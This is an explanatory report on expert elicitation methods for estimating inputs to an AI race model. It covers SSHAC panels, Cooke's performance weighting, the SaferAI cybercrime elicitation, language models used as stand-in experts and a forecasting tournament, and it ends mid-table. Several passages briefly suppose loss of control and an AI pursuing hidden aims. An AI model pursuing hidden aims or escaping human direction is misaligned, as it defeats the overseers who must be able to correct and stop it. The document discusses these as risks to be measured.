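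A SSHAC study aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs between the lowest and highest values that a competent specialist could defend. In the more elaborate studies, a small team produces the distribution in steps:

1. The team collects the data, models and methods that bear on the hazard, with help from a first workshop.
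2. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models defend them against challenge.
3. The team builds its own model, usually a "logic tree" whose branches are alternative models or values, each with a weight. It defends a preliminary version at a third workshop and then revises it.
4. A peer review panel follows the whole project and finishes with a letter confirming that the team did its job.

The team members judge the field's evidence and have to set aside their own favourite theories. NRC contrasts this with classical elicitation, which assumes that experts already have the answers and an interviewer only has to extract them.

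A logic tree is one way to handle disputes about the structure of a race model. One branch could assume, as Tan does, that an actor's restraint prevents nothing, and another could assume, as Roussel and colleagues do, that it lowers the risk. The team would have to justify the weight of each branch. NRC warns against giving a low weight to a model that the team considers indefensible just to look inclusive. It also warns that distributions tend to be too narrow, because people underestimate what they don't know and because the published models may not cover all the possibilities.

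NRC suggests showing experts early hazard results only as ratios to a base case, because those who see the actual results may adjust their inputs until the answer looks right. This precaution would suit a race model particularly well, because many AI specialists already have a personal figure for the chance of catastrophe. If they can watch the model's output while they choose the lead and the price of safety, they may reproduce that figure.

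NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a SSHAC team has captured the centre, body and range, and that the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. Confidence in the result comes from following the procedure and from the reviewers' endorsement. These protect against a team that ignores half the literature, but if the whole field is wrong, an accurate picture of its views will be wrong too. In 2024 NRC extended the approach to other technical subjects in its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, which lists advice on weighting experts as future work.

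### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's classical model scores the experts by treating them as statistical hypotheses (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). Each expert's ranges are in effect a claim about how often the truth will fall inside them, and seed questions from the expert's own field can test that claim.

Experts give three figures for every question. They think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest figure, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one (the median, which serves as the best guess) and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. These figures divide the possible values into four slots. If an expert's claims are accurate, the true answers should fall into the slots in the proportions

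p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Let s be the shares that the analysts observe over N seed questions. The mismatch between s and p is

D = 2N · Σ s·ln(s/p)

where the sum runs over the four slots and an empty slot adds nothing. D is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's claims are accurate, D follows approximately a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to 1). The calibration score is the probability that such a distribution gives a value of at least D. In other words, it is the chance that an accurate expert would do this badly through bad luck.

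The second score, information, measures how much an expert commits to. For each question, analysts take the smallest interval that contains every expert's figures and the true answer, and widen it by 10%. This is the background range. If b is the share of the background range that each slot takes up, then

information = Σ p·ln(p/b)

An expert who spreads probability evenly over the background range scores zero, and narrower ranges score higher. For quantities that vary by factors of ten or more, analysts usually measure the slots on a logarithmic scale.

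An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. In the table, three experts answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert's ranges have the same width on every question, against a background range of 0 to 100.

| Expert | True answers in each slot | Hit rate | Calibration score | Typical answers | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
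| A | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.55 | 0.376 | 76% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 23% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 45, 50, 55 | 1.76 | 0.003 | under 1% |

C's ranges are a quarter as wide as A's, which makes C's information score about three times as high. But C's calibration score is nearly 400 times lower. Calibration usually outweighs information because it varies by factors of thousands among experts, while information varies by small multiples.

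Besides the hit rate, the calibration score depends on whether an expert's best guesses tend to be too high or too low, and on the number of seeds. An expert with nine hits out of ten, like A, but whose best guess was too high on nine of the ten questions, would score only 0.055. If B had answered 20 questions with the same shares, the score would be 0.006 instead of 0.10, because bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the same results over more questions.

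Finally, experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Software tries different cut-offs, pools the remaining experts each time and keeps the cut-off whose pooled answer scores best on the seeds. In the example, a cut-off of 0.05 would drop C, and one of 0.2 would leave only A. The chosen cut-off can leave a single expert in practice too. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. In 12 of them, the best combination was the best expert alone.

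Pooling then means averaging the experts' probability distributions, using the weights. Many people instead average the low figures and the high figures, which can go badly wrong. If one expert thinks an AI lab's lead is 1 to 3 months and another thinks it is 10 to 14, this gives 5.5 to 8.5 months, which both consider implausible. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. De Vries and van de Wal averaged the low and high figures when they reanalysed an early ice-sheet elicitation. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* by testing that method on the 33 studies. Its calibration score on the seeds was poor, below 0.05, in 18 studies. The equally weighted average of the distributions scored below 0.05 in only one.

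### Do the weights help on new questions?

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when both were scored on the seed questions used to set the weights. This is weak evidence, because experts who did well on those questions will naturally look good on them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether the advantage holds on questions not used to set the weights. For each of 14 studies, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights won in 9 of the 14. If each method were equally likely to win each study, performance weights would win at least 9 of them 21% of the time.

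Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue that Clemen had raised, but objected to the test because removing a question shifts weight away from the experts who did well on it. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The record fits both experts equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining record fits the first expert four times better, the pooled chance of heads rises to 68%, and the removed tail gets only 32%. Removing a head likewise leaves that head with only 32%. Over all ten tosses, the forecasts in the test give the results a probability about a hundred times lower than the original pooled forecast does.

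The objection is sound, and later researchers mostly held back larger groups of questions. Lin and Cheng still removed one seed at a time, and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies but none across a later set of 40. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45. Some of this disagreement may come from software. Colson and Cooke report large unexplained differences between Lin and Cheng's numbers and those from the standard program. They also found small errors in Eggstaff's code, and used a corrected version for their own test.

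For each of their 33 studies, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seeds and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to hold back two. They multiplied calibration by information, as the model does, and performance weights scored higher in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in a thousand times. The ratio of the two methods' scores averaged 1.44, and ranged from 0.44 in the worst study to about 7.5 in the best. With half the seeds held back, performance weights scored higher in 22 studies and the average ratio was 1.28.

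On the held-back questions, performance weights gave answers with about twice the information of equal weights but only about 75% of the calibration score. Their advantage therefore comes from narrower ranges, which are right somewhat less often. Colson and Cooke consider a fall in the calibration score from 0.6 to 0.5 trivial when the scores of experts on one panel differ by factors of thousands. But a test on two held-back questions can hardly penalise ranges for being too narrow, while the information score rewards narrowness in full. An analyst who mainly fears missing an extreme outcome has good reason to prefer equal weights, or at least to report both.

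Cooke also invented the method that this test supports, so independent confirmation would be welcome. Practitioners have continued to use it, and the collection had grown to 49 studies with 530 experts within a few years. Weighting may not improve a particular panel. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score predicted where weighting helped, with an average advantage of 1.54 when that score was above 0.05 and 1.14 when it was below. The number of experts and the number of seeds did not predict this. Weighting therefore needs at least one good expert, and Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that under a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The method is also fairly demanding, according to Hanea and Nane in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

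Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to answer each question honestly. Cooke's scores reward honesty only over a long series of answers. Scoring each answer separately and adding up the points has a different flaw, because an expert who says a coin has a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether it lands heads 50 times out of 100 or every time.

### How high the sea could rise

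With ice sheets, as with AI races, the outcome that matters most has no precedent in the record. Physical models leave out or simplify processes that could make the ice collapse quickly. Bamber, Oppenheimer, Kopp and colleagues, including Cooke, therefore asked specialists for ranges and scored the specialists with seed questions in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019).

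The elicitors divided the problem into parts that a specialist could think about. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a follow-up paper, reprints one of the questions, which was how much Greenland will add to sea level, in millimetres relative to 2000–2010, if the world warms by 5 °C by 2100. Experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles separately for accumulation (snowfall that adds to the ice), run-off (meltwater) and discharge (ice that flows into the sea). They did the same for West and East Antarctica. The analysts used the seed questions to choose a weighted combination of the experts.

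The uncertainty in a sum of nine quantities depends on whether they tend to move together. If they are independent, low ice loss in Antarctica will often offset high ice loss in Greenland, and the total will stay near the middle of its range. If the same warm ocean drives several of them, they can all be high at once, so an extreme total is more likely. Bamber and colleagues included these links, which raised their estimates by roughly 15%. For 5 °C of warming, the pooled expert judgments gave a one-in-twenty chance that the ice sheets would raise sea level by more than 7.5 metres by 2200. The *Plain language summary* from GlobalMass, the research project behind the study, advises coastal communities not to rule out a total rise of more than two metres this century.

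The main purpose of the exercise was to estimate the upper tail, because people who build sea walls need to know how high the sea could rise. Willy Aspinall, a co-author, argued in a University of Bristol press release that looking only at the "likely" range, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had done, "will likely lead to a poor evaluation of the true risks".

It is much harder to say whether the 7.5 metres is right. Part of it depends on poorly understood processes such as marine ice cliff instability, in which tall cliffs of ice might collapse under their own weight. A specialist can know the measurements of the past twenty years very well and still be wrong about whether the cliffs will hold. An earlier ice-sheet panel, with ten experts and eleven seeds, gives reason for caution. On all its seeds, performance weights outperformed equal weights by a factor of about 2.5.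 When Colson and Cooke held back a fifth of the seeds, performance weights did slightly worse than equal weights (a ratio of 0.88), and even the held-back seeds were about quantities that scientists had measured.

A race model needs the same care over links between its inputs. Suppose experts think that the lead divided by the price of safety, L/t, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and that the rival's acceptable risk, r, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The worst combination, a small lead against a reckless rival, gives an 83% chance of disaster. That combination has a 25% chance of occurring if the two inputs are independent, but a 50% chance if rivals become more reckless when they are close behind, so that the small lead always comes with the high acceptable risk. The experts' ranges for each input are the same in both cases, so elicitors have to ask about the connection, for example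 by asking what risk a rival would accept if it were three months behind and then a year behind.

### Seed questions for an AI race

Analysts could write seed questions for all three main inputs, but those for inputs lower in the table are less closely related to the target questions.

| Input | A possible seed question | What a good score would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | How many months after one lab's model first reached a given test score did a second lab's model reach it? | Whether leads behave the same way once AI does most AI research |
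| Price of safety | By how many weeks did a particular set of safety tests delay a particular model? | What it would take to make a far more capable system safe |
| Acceptable risk | How long after its own experts first warned about a technology did a government restrict it? | What risk officials would take if they thought a rival was about to win |

A seed question about the lead may only test memory, because a specialist may remember the release dates. Cooke's method allows the answers to come in after the elicitation, so analysts could instead ask about gaps that will become measurable within a few months. Seed questions about what developers give up for safety need companies to share internal records. Seed questions about acceptable risk could test understanding of how a government behaves, but governments have rarely had to state, even privately, what chance of catastrophe they would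 accept.

The cross-validation studies can't settle whether skill on such questions would carry over, because they show only that experts who do well on some seeds tend to do well on other seeds from the same field. Analysts can rarely compare seeds with the real targets because, as Colson and Cooke point out, people turn to experts when nobody can observe the answer. On the optimistic view, seeds partly measure a general habit of giving wider ranges when one knows less, and that habit could carry over to a new subject. Knowledge of the field is less likely to carry over. An expert who has followed AI labs for years may give narrow and accurate ranges for past leads, receive most of the weight, and then give an equally narrow range for a race in which AI systems do the research.

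The weights can change the result for the earlier pair of experts who disagreed about the rival's acceptable risk. The model gives a 0% chance of disaster on the first expert's answer and 78% on the second's. If the experts' answers to ten questions about something else give the first a weight of 76% and the second 24%, the pooled chance is 19%. If the weights are reversed, it is 59%.

Performance weights are therefore a reasonable choice for the lead, where the seed questions are close to the target, provided the analysts also report the equally weighted result. For the price of safety, analysts could try performance weights as a check, watching for any weighting that gives one expert nearly all the weight. For acceptable risk, an SSHAC-style panel looks more suitable because it needs no seed questions and makes specialists on each government defend their reasons, though it could not detect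 a mistake that all of them share.

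## The SaferAI study and the effect of safety effort on risk

AI race models need experts to judge how the chance of disaster changes as a developer takes more care. No panel seems to have estimated this for each level of safety effort, but SaferAI has asked experts a question of the same form about cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) reports how nine cybersecurity experts judged the damage criminals would do with AI at each of five levels of skill. The study is probably the most fully documented elicitation on AI risk, and a panel on AI races could use the same design with levels of safety effort in place of levels of skill.

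### Four questions and a rescaling rule

The study followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which has the usual two rounds of private answers with a discussion in between. The experts give written reasons for their answers, and the discussion focuses on the questions where they differ most. They don't have to agree or change their answers, because the analysts combine the second-round answers mathematically.

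For each quantity, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists four questions in this order:

1. What, realistically, is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Cooke's method fixes the confidence at 90% and asks for a range to match. In IDEA, the experts choose a range first and then judge how much they trust it, which is supposed to reduce overconfidence. The drawback is that one expert's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 95%, so analysts can't compare them directly. The usual remedy is to stretch or shrink every range to the same confidence:

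new lower bound = B − (B − L)·S/C

new upper bound = B + (U − B)·S/C

B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the expert's stated confidence and S is the confidence the analysts want. Suppose an expert's best guess for the lead in an AI race is 4 months, with a range of 2 to 7 months, and the expert is 60% confident in that range. For 90% confidence, S/C is 1.5, and the range widens to 1 to 8.5 months.

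Rescaling the expert's range for the lead widens the race model's range for the chance of disaster from 56–88% to 47–94%. This assumes, as in the earlier worked case, that each cut of ten percentage points in that chance takes three months and that the rival's acceptable risk is 53%.

The rule assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range. Most people's uncertainty is concentrated near their best guess, so each extra ten points of confidence requires a larger increase in width. For a bell curve, going from 60% to 90% widens the range by a factor of 1.95, and the range in the example would become roughly 0.1 to 9.9 months. Rescaled ranges are therefore likely to be too narrow when experts report low confidence. The rule can also produce impossible values. If an expert's best guess for a probability is 10%, with a lowest value of 3% and 50% confidence, the new lower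 bound is −2.6%, which analysts have to replace with zero.

### Nine experts with fifty estimates each

SaferAI built models of nine kinds of cyber attack and asked its human panel about one of them, ransomware against small companies. That model has ten quantities. Some are counts or amounts, such as how many criminal groups would try the attack and how much damage each successful attack would do. The others are probabilities that an attack gets through a particular step.

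The experts estimated each quantity for five levels of AI skill, defined by the hardest task the AI could solve on a public test of hacking ability. An AI counted as able to solve a task if it succeeded more than nine times out of ten and failed most harder tasks. In each of two rounds, every expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels, and gave a range and written reasons for each. Superforecasters led an online workshop between the rounds. To limit the experts' work, SaferAI left out any step that criminals already completed at least 85% of the time without AI.

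Of the 43 experts approached for the SaferAI study, nine accepted. The work took weeks or months of part-time effort, so those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject or worried about it.

Each expert also received SaferAI's baseline estimate of each quantity without AI, based on crime statistics, security firms' reports and past incidents. In a separate check on its baselines, SaferAI changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model and sent it to a reviewer, warning him that some values might be false. He objected to all three changes, but only mildly to two of them. Where SaferAI had raised 50% to 85%, he suggested 60%, and where it had raised 70% to 90%, he thought the figures felt "a little high". SaferAI concludes that the review process works. This is weak evidence, because there was only one reviewer and he had been warned about errors. The false figure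 may also have influenced his suggestion of 60%.

### What the panel did with its ranges

Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the rest of the panel, reasoning that an expert far from the others has cause for doubt. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of a range and the distance of the best guess from the panel's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts took their distance from the group into account much more than others did.

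The measure has limits as a test of judgement. An expert who gives a narrow range far from the average may be the only one who knows the answer, and SaferAI accepts that the whole panel could be far from the truth. An expert whose ranges were all ten times too narrow could still score 0.8. The measure may also be distorted by differences in units, because it uses raw widths and distances. A count that runs into the hundreds will usually have a wider range, and a greater distance from the average, than a probability between 0 and 1. If all 50 estimates went into one calculation, this would raise the correlation even for an expert who never thought about the group.

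The experts disagreed much more about counts and amounts than about probabilities. Their disagreement about counts and amounts also grew with the AI's skill, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attacks has no upper limit. The lead and the price of safety have no upper limit either, so a panel on AI races would probably disagree more about them than about acceptable risk.

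Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, which would mean AI made the criminals less effective. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of skill.

### Two groups, two readings

SaferAI had run into larger problems in a pilot it published in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts for the chance that a criminal group succeeds at a single step, making working malware. The baseline was 25%. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The analysts then excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

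The experts worked in two groups, with 15 minutes for each of five levels of AI skill. At the fourth level, the final answers were 60%, 55% and 60% in the first group, and 33% and 33% in the second. The first group thought that an AI that could solve such hard problems would help criminals a great deal, because many of them lack technical skill. The second group thought that solving test problems is weak evidence of success in real attacks, which are messier.

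Both groups had the same evidence but disagreed about what the AI's test scores mean, so measuring the scores better would not have settled the matter. The split also shows how much a discussion can depend on who takes part. If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have found close agreement on either 33% or something near 60%, and could have wrongly concluded that the answer was known.

The pilot also exposed ambiguities in the wording. Participants asked how much time the criminals had, how good the victim's defences were, and whether the AI could solve a task once or every time. Some also felt pressure to make each estimate higher than the last because they saw the levels in rising order of difficulty.

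### From ranges to a total

To turn the panel's answers into a total risk, SaferAI first fits a probability distribution to each expert's answer on each question. For a probability, this is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For a count or amount, it is a PERT distribution, which has a lowest possible value a, a most likely value m and a highest possible value b. A computer adjusts a and b to match the expert's range and stated confidence as closely as it can. The average is then

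mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

An expert's best guess usually means the most likely value, which can be quite different from the average. If the most likely lead is 4 months and the fitted range is 0 to 14 months, the average is 5 months. Multiplying or averaging best guesses would leave out the effect of the long upper tail.

The computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Using the same expert for a whole draw keeps together answers that come from the same view of the world. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of criminal groups and the number of attacks by each, and another thinks it will multiply both by five. The first implies four times as many attacks and the second 25 times, an average of 14.5. If the computer picked an expert separately for each quantity,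 half the draws would give ten times as many attacks, which neither expert believes, and the average would fall to 12.25.

The method still draws the ten quantities separately within each expert's answers. As with the ice sheets, ignoring the links between quantities tends to make the total range too narrow. In an example of a missing link from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, more criminals would try an attack if it became more likely to succeed.

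The SaferAI study gave every expert an equal chance of being picked and did not use Cooke's weights. SaferAI would like to record predictions before experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI, and such results could later serve as seed questions. For now, it advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

### Language models as stand-in experts

The human panel covered only one of SaferAI's nine models. The estimates for the other eight came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, which was prompted in turn with descriptions of five fictional experts. The published prompts for this method include a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past. A cybersecurity expert looked through all the results for implausible values.

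SaferAI compared the human experts with the stand-ins on the ransomware model, for which both had given estimates. The stand-ins' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of counts and amounts were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so the human panel's estimate of the extra risk from AI was sometimes more than ten times as high as the stand-ins'. The five stand-ins also agreed with one another more than the humans did. The human experts grew less certain about the total risk as the AI's skill increased, as one would expect for AI that did not yet exist, but the stand-ins' uncertainty showed no clear pattern. The stand-ins sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI.

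*Scalable Delphi*, first published in February 2026, tests language-model panels on questions with known answers. In most of these tests, the panel estimated an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark from the scores of other agents. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models at the time, correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about five percentage points on average. But the panellists' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The paper warns against reading these ranges as confidence intervals.

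The good results relied on knowing which agents were involved. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and became negative on the other two. A race panel would answer questions about AI systems that don't exist yet, which is closer to the test with hidden names.

The same paper repeats SaferAI's two studies and the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation with language models in place of human experts. Near known baselines, the models' estimates were generally close to those of the human experts, but they diverged further out. Both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under high warming, while the human experts' median was 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. In the ransomware study, GPT-5.1 stayed near the baseline for the counts, while Claude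 Opus 4.1 gave larger increases than the humans for highly capable AI. SaferAI's low estimates from language models may therefore be due to the particular model it used.

Five invented experts are also much less diverse than they look. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on the two models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after feedback. Analysts who took the final spread of a single-model panel as a measure of uncertainty would be far too confident. Running several models and comparing their first-round answers is better, though models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

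Language models standing in for experts are probably more useful for finding faults in a questionnaire. In the repeat of the ransomware study, both models' estimates of the average ransom were below the baseline. The briefing had listed the share of victims who pay, 30%, next to the average payment, and most of the panellists had multiplied the two. After the researchers reworded the question, the estimates moved close to the human ones. The human expert whose answer was three times too low may have made the same mistake, since multiplying by 30% reduces a figure to a little under a third. A team planning a race elicitation could test its questions on language models in an afternoon and correct ambiguities like this before asking specialists.

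### Five levels of safety effort

The same mapping for safety effort would start with five levels of spending. An elicitor might ask: "Suppose a leading developer spends 10% of its research computing on safety until its AI can do all its researchers' work. What is the chance that this AI then causes a catastrophe?" The expert would answer the four IDEA questions for this level and then for the others. Because of the pull that participants felt in the pilot, half the experts should see the levels in rising order and half in falling order. Otherwise the order of the questions could create some of the apparent benefit of safety effort.

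A race model also needs an estimate of how much each level of safety effort delays the project. The table combines this delay with a single expert's risk estimates, using invented numbers. It assumes the project would take 18 months with no safety work and that its speed falls in proportion to the share of computing used for safety, so a 25% share extends it to 24 months.

| Share of computing spent on safety | Delay in months | Chance of disaster | Extra delay per further cut of ten percentage points |
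|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 50% | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 42% | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 2 | 34% | 1.3 months |
| 25% | 6 | 26% | 5 months |
| 50% | 18 | 20% | 20 months |

For this expert, the price of safety rises nearly thirtyfold from the first step to the last. The two-team formula has one fixed price, so it needs adjusting. With r for the rival's acceptable risk, as before, and safety meaning 1 minus the chance of disaster, the follower will overtake if

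follower's safety after making up the lead > (1 − r) × leader's safety

If time spent on safety reduces risk at a fixed rate, this gives the earlier formula. With the rates in the table, the follower's acceptable risk hardly matters. A leader six months ahead can always spend six months on safety, because a follower that skipped every precaution would only draw level, and the leader wins ties. That lowers the chance of disaster to 26%. If the follower's acceptable risk is as low as 10%, the leader can spend about nine months, but the chance of disaster only falls to 24.5%. In the fixed-rate example with the same lead, raising the follower's acceptable risk from 10% to 100% raised the chance of disaster from zero to 80%.

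The lead matters more on this curve. With a one-month lead, the chance of disaster is between 34% and 42%, depending on how much risk the follower accepts. An analyst with this expert's answers would do well to spend the remaining time on the lead and on the levels of safety that take less effort.

Another expert might think that only a very large safety effort helps. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% at each of the first four levels and everywhere between them, and drops to 20% only at the top level. A leader that is six months ahead can then choose the top level without being overtaken if the follower's acceptable risk is below 37.5%. If it is higher, the follower would overtake, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. The follower's acceptable risk is therefore crucial under this expert's estimates. Asking about only two levels would not be enough to tell these experts apart, which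 is a good reason to ask about five.

### No baseline to start from

Criminals were attacking companies long before they had AI, so SaferAI's experts could start from a record of past attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, has no such baseline. The baseline directly affects how much time a given reduction in risk requires. Suppose two experts agree that raising the safety share from 5% to 25% would cut the chance of disaster by two fifths. If one thinks the chance at the 5% level is 50% and the other thinks it is 5%, the cut is 20 percentage points for the first and two points for the second. In the invented example, the change takes about five months. The time per ten-point cut is then 2.5 months for the first expert and 25 months for the second, although they agree on the proportion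 by which safety work reduces risk.

Elicitors should therefore ask separately for the chance of disaster at one level of safety effort and for the proportional reduction at each higher level. Safety engineers may have evidence about the reductions, for instance from how many planted faults a larger testing team finds, even if nobody has much evidence about the initial chance.

A range for a probability is also harder to interpret when the event happens only once. In the cyber study, the range was for a success rate over many attacks, which somebody could in principle count. A race has only one outcome, so an expert who gives a 20% chance of disaster, with a range of 5% to 50%, could mean several things. One way to make the question clearer is to ask how far the expert's own estimate might move after two more years of research. The answers would also show which experts expect to learn something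 useful in that time.

### Disputes about how a disaster would happen

SaferAI's attack models consist of steps that must all succeed, and security specialists broadly agree on what the steps are. Specialists on catastrophic AI risk agree less about how a catastrophe would happen. One may expect an AI to pursue hidden aims, another may expect a rushed release of a flawed system, and a third may worry most about somebody stealing the AI. More testing might help a lot with a flawed system and very little with theft. If the elicitor asks only for the total risk, the answers will mix these views.

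*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that breaking the question into routes makes it easier to answer and shows which step matters most. However, even a detailed list will miss some routes. Experts may also have different mechanisms in mind for the same step, so that their combined answers don't describe any coherent scenario. The number of questions grows quickly as well. Three routes with four steps each, at five levels of safety effort, require 60 estimates.

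Models of this kind can include a "leak", the probability that the event happens by a route outside the model. SaferAI set its leak to zero for simplicity. For loss of control, the leak could be a large part of the risk, and safety work on the known routes might not reduce it. Suppose the known routes carry a 30% chance of disaster and the unknown ones 15%. If these are independent, the total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.85, or 40.5%. Safety work that cuts the known part to 10% brings the total to 23.5%, and no amount of such work can bring it below 15%. The two-team formula assumes that total safety is possible, so an elicitor should ask every expert what chance of disaster would remain after unlimited spending on safety.

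### Spending that doesn't buy safety

Spending is easy to count but can be a poor measure of safety effort, since a developer could use a quarter of its computing on tests that miss the real danger. Gan's fitted safety yield doesn't resolve this problem, because it depends on assumptions about the extent to which safety learning needs dedicated computing. A panel asked about spending might split much as the pilot's two groups did, with some experts assuming that the developer spends the money well and others assuming that nobody knows how to do so.

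SaferAI's levels described what an AI could do, however much its developer had spent on it, and safety levels could likewise describe results. For example, at a low level outside testers might find half of the dangerous behaviours that a separate team had deliberately planted in an AI, and at a high level they might find nearly all of them. Engineers would estimate how long it takes to reach each level, and analysts could check those estimates as test results came in. Other experts would estimate the chance of disaster at each level, which is still a matter of judgement. An expert who thinks the tests are irrelevant could give the same figure at all five levels. That pattern looked like a mistake in the cyber study, but here it could be a considered view, and the expert's written reasons would show which it was.

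### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some safety work also makes AI more useful. Methods for getting a system to follow instructions reliably, for instance, can reduce accidents and help the developer's own researchers work faster. In the invented example, if a fifth of the computing used for safety also advances capability, a 25% safety share delays the project by 4.5 months instead of six, and a 50% share by 12 months instead of 18. The leader can then do more safety work for the same delay.

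Faster progress may itself be dangerous, so the elicitor has to hold the AI's capability fixed. If the question gives a date instead, experts may assume that a developer that does more safety work will also have a more capable AI by then, and their answers will combine the effects of both on risk. The elicitor should describe the AI's abilities and ask for the chance of disaster when a developer reaches them. A separate question should cover how much safety work delays the developer in reaching each level, after counting any help that work gives to capability.

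The elicitor would also need to ask how much of the benefit reaches the rival. If the leader publishes its methods and the rival uses them to move two months faster, a six-month lead shrinks to four months. If the leader then spends all four months on safety, the chance of disaster on the invented curve is 30% instead of 26%, unless the published methods also make the rival more careful.

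## Forecasting panels and the disagreement between kinds of expert

The experts in the SaferAI study all came from one profession, but a race model needs answers from several. People who know the same facts can give very different numbers depending on whether they build AI, study governments or forecast for a living. The size of these disagreements and the reasons for them affect who should sit on a panel and how analysts should combine the answers.

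### Four months of debate

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for threats to humanity's survival, because it takes a long time to learn which forecasters were accurate and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then helped run a tournament that also paid participants for persuading one another and for predicting one another's answers.

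The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and reported the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Most of the superforecasters had earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's geopolitical forecasting tournament.

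| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median specialist |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills about 800 million people or more | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | about 3% |

In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. People who estimated a high risk from AI also tended to estimate high risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the gap may reflect different general views of how dangerous the world is.

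Neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format as well as the subject. One, on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details. Another thought that a strong team identity had made both sides stubborn. Among the specialists, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

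In a side experiment with members of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when the organisers asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on specialists and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test this. An elicitor who thinks a rival's acceptable risk could be very low should therefore ask for it both as odds and as a percentage.

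### Which group was right about the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

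Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
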